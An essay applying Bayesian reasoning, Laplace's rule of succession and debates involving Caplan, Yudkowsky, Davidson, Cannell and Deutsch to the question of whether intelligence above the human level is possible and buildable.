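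Yudkowsky calls it a *demand for particular proof* when someone insists on one kind of evidence that could not be available yet even if the claim were true. His main example is cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A critic may say he will take cryonics seriously when he sees a patient revived, which a friend of Yudkowsky's compared to refusing to board a plane until it has arrived at its destination. Revival depends on technology that nobody has, so there would be no revived patients today even if cryonics were going to work.

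The reader who asked Caplan about the first atomic bomb had found a similar case. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion before the test in New Mexico in July 1945. But for most of the preceding years nobody had enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so there would have been no explosion whether or not a bomb could work. The lack of one was therefore no evidence that a bomb was impossible. Physicists did have other evidence, from measuring the energy that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits and from knowing that it also releases neutrons that can split more nuclei.

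Asking people what would convince them is still useful. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post said he often does this, and that creationists commonly ask for a dog that gives birth to a cat. Such a birth would be evidence *against* evolution, so the request at least shows where the misunderstanding lies. A programmer in the same discussion described colleagues who would not write automated tests for their software until published studies proved that tests always save time. They could have tried writing tests on their own projects and learned something within weeks.

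### The same reasoning applied to machines

Yudkowsky also objected to people who want to see a complete artificial general intelligence before they agree that its dangers deserve attention. He called this a demand for particular proof, admitted that it was not exactly like the other cases, and left the details as an exercise for the reader.

Let H be the claim that an intelligence much greater than the best human's is possible. The lack of an observed example counts as evidence against H unless we know of a fact that makes observing one improbable even if H is true, and that is not itself evidence against H.

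The obvious candidate is that nobody knows how to build an intelligence greater than ours. This meets the first condition but not the second, because somebody might have found out how by now if greater intelligence is possible, but nobody could have if it is impossible. Our ignorance is therefore some evidence against H, and how much depends on how difficult the task would be. The time camera is different, because whether we can film the past has nothing to do with whether apes evolved.

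A better excuse for the lack of an example is a fact that would hold whatever the limits of intelligence are. In 1950, because of the state of electronics, the world had only a handful of electronic computers, each with less memory than a single digital photograph takes up today. A person in 1950 could therefore learn almost nothing about H from the lack of a superintelligent computer, just as people without uranium could learn nothing from the lack of an explosion.

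Now for some numbers, all of them invented. Start with an 80 percent probability that much greater intelligence is possible, and suppose that nobody could see an example if it were not, which ignores mistaken sightings. Let *s* be the probability that people would have seen one by now if it were possible. If they have seen none, the probability of H becomes

0.8 × (1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.8 × *s*).

If nobody could have seen an example yet, *s* is 0 and the probability stays at 80 percent. With a 30 percent chance of having seen one, the probability falls to 0.56/0.76, or about 74 percent. With a 90 percent chance, it falls to 0.08/0.28, or about 29 percent.

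Two people who agree on the 80 percent can thus end up on opposite sides because they disagree about *s*. Anyone who says that the lack of an example means nothing is claiming that *s* is zero, while anyone who finds it decisive is claiming that *s* is close to 1. Both need to support their figure. Evolution also affects *s*, because it had hundreds of millions of years to produce something cleverer than us. A person who thinks it would probably have done so if it could should use a higher figure, even for 1950.

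For machines, *s* was probably small when Caplan was writing. In 2013 researchers had only recently got computers to name objects in photographs with reasonable accuracy, and very few people were trying to build anything more general. A superintelligence would have been surprising then even if one is physically possible. Caplan's observation was correct, but it should not have much lowered anyone's probability that superintelligence is possible.

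If greater intelligence is possible, the chance that an example would have appeared by now rises as people build and test more capable systems. Suppose that, in that case, each coming decade of serious work has an even chance of producing one. Someone who starts out 80 percent confident that greater intelligence is possible has odds of 4 to 1. Each decade without an example halves those odds, so the probability falls to 67 percent after one decade, 50 percent after two and 33 percent after three. This holds only if the work continues. If governments banned it for ten years, the ban would explain the lack of an example, and the odds should not change.

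Success would have a much more sudden effect, because one genuine example would prove that greater intelligence is possible. An apparent example is weaker evidence, because tests can be wrong. If the probability of such a report is 50 percent when greater intelligence is possible and 5 percent, through some error, when it isn't, the report has a likelihood ratio of 10. It would raise someone's confidence that greater intelligence is possible from 80 percent to about 98 percent.

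### The prince who had never seen ice

Caplan said that superintelligence goes against everything he observes. This could mean that it contradicts his experience or only that it does not conform to it. Hume drew this distinction in *Of Miracles* with a story about an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, because all the water he had ever seen was liquid and he needed very strong testimony to accept that it could turn solid. But in Hume's view the reports only failed to conform to the prince's experience and did not contradict it.

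Hume explained the difference in a note. The people of Sumatra have always seen water flow in their own climate, so they would rightly be astonished if one of their rivers froze. They have never seen water in Moscow in winter, so they can't be sure what it does there. Hume called putting water in a cold place "making a new experiment", and beforehand people can only guess the result from analogy. Their guess would be wrong, because water stays liquid down to the freezing point and then turns hard, rather than stiffening gradually as it cools. A prince who cooled a bowl of it from 35 to 15 degrees would have seen no sign that it would freeze.

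Caplan's experience is of high-IQ adults, as the Sumatrans' was of water in a warm climate. If a psychologist announced that thirty years of research had tripled her own intelligence, that would contradict his experience. But as a reader on Econlib pointed out to him, a machine is in different circumstances, because its designers can rewrite its program and give it a hundred times the memory. Nobody had observed what happens in those circumstances, so the prediction didn't contradict Caplan's experience. A claim of superintelligence would contradict experience only if it were about something people had already observed. For example, a company might claim that last year's chatbot, which millions of people have used, had been vastly cleverer than everyone all along.

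This distinction gives advocates only limited help, because if greater intelligence lies outside experience, then experience neither rules it out nor supports it. Elsewhere in the same essay, Hume says that people listen greedily to travellers' tales of sea and land monsters. The prince would have heard about ice and monsters from the same sort of people, and both were equally outside his experience, so he was right to want more than a story.

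However, a prince who demands too much evidence will never learn anything. Millican (2025) writes in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that the example seems to imply we should never accept other people's reports of surprising new phenomena, which would make scientific progress impossible. Millican reads the note about Sumatra as Hume's attempt to deal with this, and remarks that the real problem was the prince's poor understanding of the laws of nature. The prince could have improved it without waiting for his own river to freeze, by questioning several travellers separately or sending a servant up a high mountain. Hume's own maxim was that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", so the prince should have become more confident with each report that agreed, rather than believing nothing until he saw it himself.

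### Counting the failures

Instead of arguing about what people would have seen by now, one can try to get a number from the record itself. Laplace's rule of succession works for failures as well as for successes. Assume that each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, each value of *p* has a weight of (1 − *p*)^*n*, because that is how likely the failures were if *p* was the true value. The weighted average of *p* is then

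[1 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))] / [1 / (*n* + 1)] = 1 / (*n* + 2).

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt to build a machine that matches people at everything, there had been 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. Cook mentions a related shortcut, the rule of three, by which one can be about 95 percent confident after *n* trials without a success that the chance of success per trial is below 3/*n*, or 4.3 percent for 70 failures.

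Davidson (2021) tried this method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* and then explained what is wrong with it. He was forecasting when people will build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. That is a lower bar than superintelligence. With 64 failures by 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the following year. The chance of sixteen more failures was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the probability of success by 2036 was about 20 percent.

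The rule gives implausibly high probabilities at the start of the record. With no trials, it gives 1/2, so the scientists at Dartmouth would have had an even chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never go that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. It is 83 percent if a trial lasts two years and 99 percent if it lasts a month.

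By now this second problem has mostly gone away. After 70 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives about a 12 percent chance of success in the next ten years, whether a trial is a month, a year or two years. The estimate still depends heavily on whether trials are measured in time. One could instead count a trial each time the total amount of research, or the computing power behind the largest AI systems, grows by a fixed percentage. Both have grown very fast in recent years, so a single recent year may contain more trials than several years in the 1970s.

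Davidson replaced the even chance of success on the first trial with a lower one based on comparable projects. For example, he listed eleven major scientific and technical efforts that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. He settled on 1 in 300 for the first year, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all his arguments for these figures fairly weak. The probability of success by 2036 was then 4 percent if he counted calendar years, 8 percent if he counted researchers' working years, and 15 percent if he counted growth in computing power. He combined the three, allowed a 10 percent chance that such a machine is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

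In this model, failures lower the estimated chance of success only slightly. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300, it is still 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. The failures are also only weak evidence that such a machine is impossible. Someone who put the chance of impossibility at 10 percent in 1956, and who counted calendar years in this way, should have raised it to only about 12 percent by 2020. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low probability of success by 2036. Anyone who puts that probability below about 5 percent must be relying mainly on an expectation they would have held before the research began.

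Davidson also had to decide when to start counting failures. He started in 1956 because we can learn very little from earlier failures, which is another case of screening off. Counting all of human history would treat periods like the Middle Ages, when people weren't trying to build a thinking machine and had nothing to build it with, as centuries of failed attempts. He also gave some weight to a start in 2000, around the time when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable.

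A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's model, objected that no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability of its own exists, and called the method useless. That is too harsh, but the objection is serious. Davidson grants that a constant chance of success each year is unrealistic. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, success is very improbable in the early years, so early failures carry almost no information. After a few decades, the two kinds of model gave estimates of the chance of success in the next trial that were within a factor of two of each other.

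The larger weakness is that the only result the model uses is whether anyone has succeeded yet. A machine that can barely play draughts and one that falls just short of the best people at everything both count as failures. Davidson left out such differences on purpose because he wanted a starting point to which people could add other evidence. In 2021 he thought the probability for the next few years should be lower than his model gave, because the best systems were nowhere near general intelligence. Test results since then might justify a different adjustment, but counting failures can't determine whether to raise or lower the probability.

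### When the excuse expires

The main objection to all this is that people can defend any claim by saying "it could not be seen yet". An inventor may say that his perpetual motion machine only needs better bearings. Supporters of cryonics can explain any number of decades without a revival by saying that the necessary medicine is still to come. Kruel had a similar worry when he complained of a framework whose parts supported only each other.

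Part of the answer is that screening off leaves a claim's probability unchanged. In the example above, the probability stayed at 80 percent because it started at 80 percent. Someone who gives the perpetual motion machine one chance in a billion, because it conflicts with very well-tested physics, should still give it the same odds after hearing about the bearings. The inventor has explained why there is no working model without giving any reason to expect one.

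Whoever uses this excuse must also say what people could see now if the claim were true, and when the lack of an example will start to count against it. Supporters of cryonics can do the first part, because a microscope can show whether a preserved brain has kept its fine structure. People who believe in greater-than-human intelligence can do it too. If the human level were a natural barrier, one would expect machines to improve quickly until they approached the best human performance, and then to slow down on one task after another, even on tests that leave plenty of room for higher scores. If there is no barrier there, they should mostly pass that level without slowing down. Researchers can check which happens long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

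For the second part, the defender has to commit to a figure in advance. For example, she might say that if greater intelligence is possible and research continues at its present scale, there is a 60 percent chance that people will have seen an example by 2050. If she starts out 80 percent confident that it is possible and no example has appeared by then, her confidence should fall to about 62 percent. She may reply that the problem was harder than she thought, and sometimes that will be fair. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. They couldn't, probably because he had badly underestimated the difficulty. But someone who gives that explanation should also trust her next estimate less, and if she gives it every time a prediction fails, the 60 percent didn't reflect what she really believed.

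Sceptics need to commit themselves in the same way. Yudkowsky predicted that people who demand to see a working nanomachine would not be satisfied by a ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins in every living cell, and would find some clause to exclude it. A sceptic of superintelligence can likewise say that each new result isn't real intelligence, which protects his view from contrary evidence just as saying "not yet" protects the other side's. To avoid this, he has to specify beforehand which tasks a machine must do and which people it must beat. Caplan didn't do this, so it was unclear whether the chess software that one of his readers brought up should count.

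## Arguments that intelligence above the human level is possible

A good excuse for the lack of an example leaves the probability of greater intelligence where it was. Anyone who wants that probability to be high needs positive reasons, and AI Impacts offers some in an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Nobody knows of a reason to think that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence.
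3. Artificial minds would escape some of the constraints on brains and have advantages of their own.
4. Intelligence above the human level is therefore very likely to be physically possible.
5. People can probably build it, because the usual obstacles to making a possible thing don't seem to apply.

### Brains as an existence proof

An actual instance of something proves that it is possible, and AI Impacts uses the whole population of human brains as its instance. Cost complicates the argument. If a brain could hold only enough information for one career, a machine able to follow any career would have to store much more than a brain does, and might cost more too. AI Impacts measures the cost of a task by the wages of whoever does it, rather than the cost of maintaining the human race. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether one mind could do everything.

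The philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that the brain is itself a machine, made of parts that obey laws. He is replying to critics who agree that brains think but deny that a machine could. If people learn to simulate the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, they will have an artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average person.

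J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that an artificial mind needn't be an ordinary computer. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can capture. If so, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a simulated brain might have no real mind, but Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He thinks the main remaining objection is that something non-mechanical does part of the brain's work.

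All this takes an advocate only as far as the human level.

### Room above the best players

It is much harder to show that people are not near the limit, because the lack of a known limit doesn't prove that none exists. AI Impacts grants that people are at or near the limit in some tasks. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and an ordinary adult can choose lunch from a menu or write down a phone number about as well as anyone could, though a machine might do it faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts thinks that many other tasks, such as Go, leave plenty of room for improvement, but it admits that it has not seen a careful accounting.

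Go provides direct evidence that a program can play a game better than the best humans. People have played Go for more than two thousand years, and many have devoted their lives to it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned partly from records of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself for three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. These results are evidence against the view, reasonable before 2016, that the best professionals were close to perfect play.

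Yudkowsky used the game of Go to argue that the best human performance is not, in general, a guide to the best possible performance. He made the argument in a reply for MIRI (2017) to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. No human, not even the mathematician John von Neumann, could have worked out the whole strategy of Go alone and then decisively beaten the world's masters, but a program did so in three days. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who thinks the best human performance is a good guide in another field, such as science, has to explain why it was such a bad one in Go.

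In chess we can estimate the size of the gap. The standard rating system predicts that a player with a lead of *d* points will score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with half a point for a draw. A lead of 200 points, about the gap that the chess enthusiast on Econlib described, gives 0.76. The best programs now have ratings of around 3,600 on the lists that computer chess enthusiasts keep, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. That lead of about 720 points gives 0.98, which is what a player would score by winning nearly every game and conceding a draw about once in thirty. The estimate is rough, because these programs earn their ratings almost entirely against one another.

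Chess and Go suit machines unusually well. The rules never change, the players can see everything, and a computer can tell at once who has won, so a program can easily practise millions of times. Nobody can practise curing a disease that way. The room for improvement on the best human play also varies a great deal from game to game. Marion Tinsley, the great draughts champion, lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, and in 2007 computer scientists proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so he can't have had much room to improve. Although the results in chess and Go can't establish whether scientific research is more like Go or draughts in this respect, they do show that clever, highly motivated people can study something for centuries without getting close to the limit. Even strong Go programs haven't reached that limit, since they still have exploitable weaknesses.

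A more general argument is mathematical. MIRI compares ways of predicting a series of coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works well for a coin that lands heads about that often. Laplace's rule of succession adapts to a coin with any fixed bias, but if the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, it ends up giving heads about a one-in-three chance each time. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts nearly every toss. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every program that could have produced the series and favours the shorter ones, would also find patterns that people miss.

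In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to agents that act as well as predict. They measure intelligence as average performance across all tasks a computer could specify, with more weight on the simpler ones. By definition, a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score.

The mathematics of Solomonoff induction and AIXI partly answers Kelly's objection that intelligence has no single scale, since some methods can handle a wider range of problems than others and people are not at the top. But computers can only run approximations of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The mathematics therefore shows that intelligence above the human level is logically possible, but not how far above it a physical machine could get.

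### Differences between people

Carl, the reader who answered Caplan on Econlib, argued that whatever makes one person smarter than another continues beyond the human range. A simple model with invented figures shows how that could be true. Suppose 400 genetic differences affect intelligence, everyone has an even chance of inheriting the helpful version of each, and every helpful version adds the same amount. The average person then has 200 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 400 × ½ × ½), so almost everyone who has ever lived has between 140 and 260. A person with all 400 would be 20 standard deviations above the average. Such a person is possible in this model, although nobody will ever be born with that combination by luck.

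The argument assumes that the benefits of gene variants keep adding up, which is doubtful. A variant that helps an ordinary brain might do nothing, or do harm, alongside 300 others. Chollet saw a hint of this in the higher rates of certain mental illnesses among people with very high IQs. MIRI replied that any biological system tends to break down outside the conditions in which it evolved. A chimpanzee far cleverer than its companions would probably be prone to disorders too, but this would not show that chimpanzees are close to the limit of intelligence.

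Chollet also used human variation to argue for the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if greater intelligence brought proportionally greater power, the cleverest people would have solved the major unsolved problems and taken over the world. MIRI replies that even the cleverest people have nearly the same brain as everyone else. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. On this view, Einstein had an ordinary human brain that worked unusually well, not one that was a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. The cleverest humans are therefore a poor guide to the limits of intelligence, just as the cleverest chimpanzees would have been a poor guide to whether anyone could reach the Moon.

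An e-book chapter, *Plenty of Room Above Us*, describes the difference between Einstein and a village idiot as tiny compared with the difference between the idiot and a mouse. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence about whether intelligence above Einstein's is possible, because the gap between people and mice would be just as large if human intelligence were the highest possible.

### Why evolution might have stopped here

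The case for intelligence above the human level is stronger if evolution stopped at people for some reason other than having reached a limit. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency* suggested such a reason, writing that people are "the dumbest species possible that still manages to coordinate and accumulate technology." Evolution usually needs many thousands of generations to make a large change, whereas a culture can change radically in a few dozen. The first species clever enough to build a civilisation would therefore do so before evolution had time to make it much cleverer.

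The dates don't fit this argument perfectly. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and nobody farmed until roughly 12,000 years ago, so evolution had time to raise intelligence further. Intelligence may have levelled off well before civilisation began. But that could be because the drawbacks of greater intelligence outweighed its benefits, rather than because greater intelligence was impossible. A larger brain needs more food, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Evolution also has to proceed by small steps that are each beneficial. MIRI points out that it never produced animals with steel bones or with wheels for limbs, though engineers routinely use steel and wheels.

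This argument removes a reason for thinking that human intelligence is at the limit. It doesn't show how far away the limit is, because human intelligence might already have been close to it when further improvements stopped being worth the biological resources they required.

### What faster hardware would buy

The third premise starts from measurements in Bostrom's 2014 book, which AI Impacts quotes from a summary by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second. A modern processor runs at about 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times the rate of a neuron firing 200 times a second. Nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres a second at most, and light is about a million times faster. Supercomputers can also fill a warehouse, and they don't get tired.

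Hardly anyone disputes the rough size of these numbers, but they compare different things. One clock cycle and one firing neuron do different amounts of work, and a brain has about 80 billion neurons working at once. The chip in a washing machine also switches far faster than any neuron. Speed and size make better thinking possible only if someone finds software that uses them well, and the hardware figures are no evidence that such software exists. In living brains, organisation must matter as well as size, because the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the outer layer that handles much of a mammal's thinking, while people have about 20 billion.

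Still, speed can change which methods are practical. Another commenter under *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of a programmer who has to compute the sine of an angle. If the program has only two clock cycles, it must look up the answer in a giant stored table. With 200 cycles, a short program can calculate the answer instead. Brains recognise what they see in between a tenth of a second and a second, which leaves time for perhaps a dozen to a hundred steps in a row. If there are excellent ways of thinking that need a thousand quick steps, evolution could not have used them. Nobody has shown that such methods exist for reasoning in general, but engineers could look for them.

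Other advantages depend less on speed. Genewein and colleagues note that people can copy a program together with everything it has learned, and that identical copies can pool their experience directly. By contrast, a surgeon who retires takes her skill with her. They also mention drawbacks of digital systems. Analogue devices such as brains may be able to use less energy, and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep abstractions because they take in and give out information so slowly. A machine with fast connections might never need to form them. The DeepMind report leaves it unclear whether training on human data is enough to solve this problem.

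Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives". The qualification matters because a group can perform much worse than its members' combined abilities suggest. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online with guidance from four chess masters. MIRI attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech. Copies of a machine might cooperate better, but this is also a claim about software.

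### A researcher a hundred times faster

If an ordinary research scientist's mind ran on a computer exactly as it had run in her brain, but 100 times faster, she would do a year's thinking in 3.65 days and 4,000 years' thinking in a 40-year career. Would she be more intelligent than she was before?

Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, is not an increase in intelligence. Chess gives some support to this, because extra time doesn't make up for a beginner's lack of skill. A grandmaster who plays thirty beginners at once usually beats them all, despite spending only a few seconds on each move while they have several minutes.

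We normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. A colleague who saw only a person's results and their dates could not tell whether that person was thinking faster or better. In some work, thinking faster leads to thinking better. For example, a chess program with more time examines more positions and plays better moves, and a faster program can examine more positions in the same time.

Her performance would be superhuman compared with that of researchers of her own calibre who had the same deadline, but not if they had 100 times as long as she did. She would be a superintelligence only if she had already been close to the best in virtually every field, which no scientist is. A critic can therefore refuse to call her more intelligent, but has still accepted that a machine could do far more intellectual work than any person.

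Her output would rise by less than a factor of 100, because the rest of the world would not speed up with her. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of her working time and the remainder is waiting, she will finish her projects

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/100)

times as fast. If half her time goes on waiting for cell cultures to grow, she is only about twice as fast as before. If a tenth does, she is about nine times as fast.

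MIRI imagined AI researchers running 1,000 times faster, who could use computers but not run new laboratory experiments, and guessed that the field might advance 50 times as fast. The same formula, with 1,000 in place of 100, implies that thinking makes up about 98 percent of their work. That seems high for people who spend so much time waiting for programs to finish, although MIRI expected them to switch to smaller and quicker experiments.

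### Is the brain already efficient?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) questions the hardware comparison. He argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be on roughly 10 watts, and that its slowness helps keep its power use that low. He estimates that a brain-like device running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, and that one running a million times faster would need 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the Sun.

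On this view, a clock that ticks ten million times faster does not directly produce thought that is ten million times faster. Cannell thinks that a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, can do about as many operations a second as a brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory, so it takes about 1,000 of them to hold one network the size of a brain. Together they could run 1,000 copies of that network at roughly human speed, but not one copy 1,000 times faster. If he is right, an AI researcher that thinks much faster than a human is much further off than the speeds of neurons and processors suggest.

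However, Cannell estimates that if people knew how the brain learns, they could train such a network on those 1,000 processors in about a month, for about a million dollars. By the end of that month, the copies of the network would have more than 80 years of experience between them. The essay also does not consider how efficient the mind's software is, such as the methods that people use to discover new physics. Cannell accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at tasks like multiplying large numbers, which they did not evolve to do.

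Many of Cannell's readers thought that he was measuring the wrong thing. One compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on few calories, while an aeroplane burns far more fuel but gets from New York to London much sooner. Another put the cost of Cannell's artificial agents at $2,000 a year each and considered that negligible. A third asked whether the same argument would show that animals' brains are close to optimal. If so, a mouse's brain can be as efficient for its size as a person's, and efficiency does not prevent large differences in intelligence.

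Energy could limit how many such machines there are. In the discussion of *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one participant calculated that if each drew 20 kilowatts, all the power in the world would run only 250 million of them. Each would use over a thousand times as much power as a brain, but it could still be more intelligent than a human.

The physics is also in dispute. A computer that erases one bit of information at room temperature must give off at least 0.02 electronvolts of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Cannell put the practical figure at about 1 electronvolt, arguing that a reliable bit needs more energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replied that a machine could recover most of that energy. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving information, since a hard disk drifting through space carries its data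 any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, the only kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

Cannell also helped pay for a contest to check his claims. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the contest drew over a hundred technical comments. One contestant calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable can carry data using about a two-hundredth of the energy that Cannell had given as the minimum. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view. He became much more sceptical, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

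Even if Cannell were entirely right, his arguments would not show that intelligence is limited to the human level. He was mainly arguing against the idea that a machine could make itself vastly more efficient almost overnight. When another commenter said he had claimed that AI can't reach extreme superhuman levels, he replied that he certainly didn't believe that.

### From possible to buildable

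AI Impacts gave two examples of things that are possible but that people may never be able to make on purpose. One is the exact water of Niagara Falls. The other comes from cryptography. A hash function turns any file into a short code. Calculating the code takes an instant, but with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to a file that produces it. If the code is 256 bits long, guessing would take about 10^77 attempts. Such a file must exist, though, because the code was calculated from one.

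AI Impacts doesn't explain at length why building an intelligence should be easier than finding a file that matches a given code, but there are two good reasons. First, a great many designs would work. Second, people can tell when they are getting closer, because a program that reasons a little better than the last one gets more answers right. A nearly correct file gives no such clue, since changing a single letter scrambles the whole code. A critic can reply that small improvements may lead to a dead end, as they did in the evolution of animals that might have done well on wheels. AI Impacts also noted in 2022 that existing systems could already recognise images and produce human-like writing, and took this as weak evidence that similar methods could go further.

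Chalmers argues that people will probably create human-level AI by a method that they can extend. He expects that extending it will produce what he calls AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, unless a war or a deliberate decision stops them. Parents already create human-level intelligence without knowing how it works, but Chalmers notes that biological reproduction is not obviously an extendible method, since it doesn't follow that people who have better sex will have babies who are geniuses.

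The philosopher Prinz (2013) calls this reasoning problematic. A critic who heard Chalmers present it as a talk complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that he had neither defined his terms nor given a single reason for his premises. The published article does both, but there is a gap between two of its arguments. Chalmers relies on brain simulation to show that machines can reach the human level, but an exact copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine that reported on one of his talks, he didn't think brain simulation could be extended beyond that level and considered simulated evolution the most plausible way to go further.

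The argument depends on how a program is trained. Training it only to imitate people may do little to make it better than they are. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and improved by playing itself, which worked because the rules of Go always determine who has won. Fields like history and business strategy have no such rules, so people who want to extend a method beyond the human level there will need another way to tell that an answer is better than their own.

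## Arguments that the human level is at or near a limit

Some people doubt that any method can be extended beyond the human level, because they think human intelligence is at or near a limit. They have to show that a limit exists and that people are close to it, and the second is much harder to show.

Some tasks have a ceiling that people can reach. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A game lasts at most nine moves, so a computer can quickly check every possible game and confirm that two players who make no mistakes always draw. No machine could do better against such a player. Chess is finite too, so it also has a ceiling, but programs have shown that human champions were nowhere near it.

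MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) offers a quick check for arguments about limits: asking why they don't also prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Tic-tac-toe passes this check because we can find the ceiling exactly by counting the games, and chimpanzees are below it.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that no mind could understand anything that people are unable to understand. He makes the case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, and he explained it again to the podcaster Patel, in *David Deutsch*. His reasoning is roughly this:

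1. Apart from limits of speed and memory, a brain can run any program that a computer can run.
2. People can overcome those limits with tools, including whatever technology a rival mind uses.
3. No special organ of insight is out of reach, because an artificial device could compute the same signals and do the organ's job.
4. People can therefore reach any explanation that another mind can reach.

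The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that this amounted to believing in the supernatural, and that if we accept a realm only superhumans can explain, we might as well have kept the Greek gods.

Even if Deutsch is right, intelligence could still far exceed the human level. His argument is about which explanations a mind could eventually reach, and it sets aside speed and memory. It doesn't rule out a machine that discovers in a week what would take people three hundred years, and such a machine would outperform everyone alive. A person who kept up by attaching the same hardware to her brain would not show what people can do unaided.

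Some of the premises are doubtful too. Universal computation requires unlimited memory, as Kelly noted, and no person has that. One of Deutsch's defenders replied that people can create more memory when they need it. A critic answered that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably work through an enormous calculation without understanding the result, so being able to compute everything is not the same as being able to understand everything. The defender pointed out that Deutsch doesn't equate the two. That answers the objection, but it also means that theorems about universal computers can't establish Deutsch's conclusion. His claim that people are universal explainers is then a conjecture, and it is hard to test because nobody can give an example of an idea that no person can have.

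More than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't reliably add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, unless someone has brain damage, the obstacle is software, meaning roughly what a person has learned and wants to learn. He guessed that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone transferred the program from a human mind, neuron by neuron. This guess creates a difficulty for him, because if better software alone could raise an ape's brain to the human level, still better software might raise a human brain, or a computer, above it.

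Deutsch avoids this by treating universality as something a mind either has or lacks. DragonGod, a LessWrong user who holds a similar view, wrote that once a mind is universal, there is nowhere higher to jump. Another user asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then asked about 80 and 90, and finally asked exactly where universality begins. If there is no such point, universality is a matter of degree, and something could have more of it than the cleverest human. Deutsch can reply that the threshold is below almost everyone. But DragonGod came to accept that an AI might think about many things at once and solve, in a reasonable time, problems that would take mathematicians centuries.

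### Hard problems and unpredictable ones

Computer scientists have found limits that apply to every thinker. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With twenty cities there are 19!/2 possible trips, or about 6 × 10^16, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that no method can solve every such problem exactly without the work growing explosively as the number of cities increases. Designing computer chips involves similar problems, so a machine trying to improve its own hardware would face them too.

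Speed helps little with problems where the work grows exponentially with size. If the work doubles with each added item, a machine a million times faster than its rival can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, since 2^20 is about a million.

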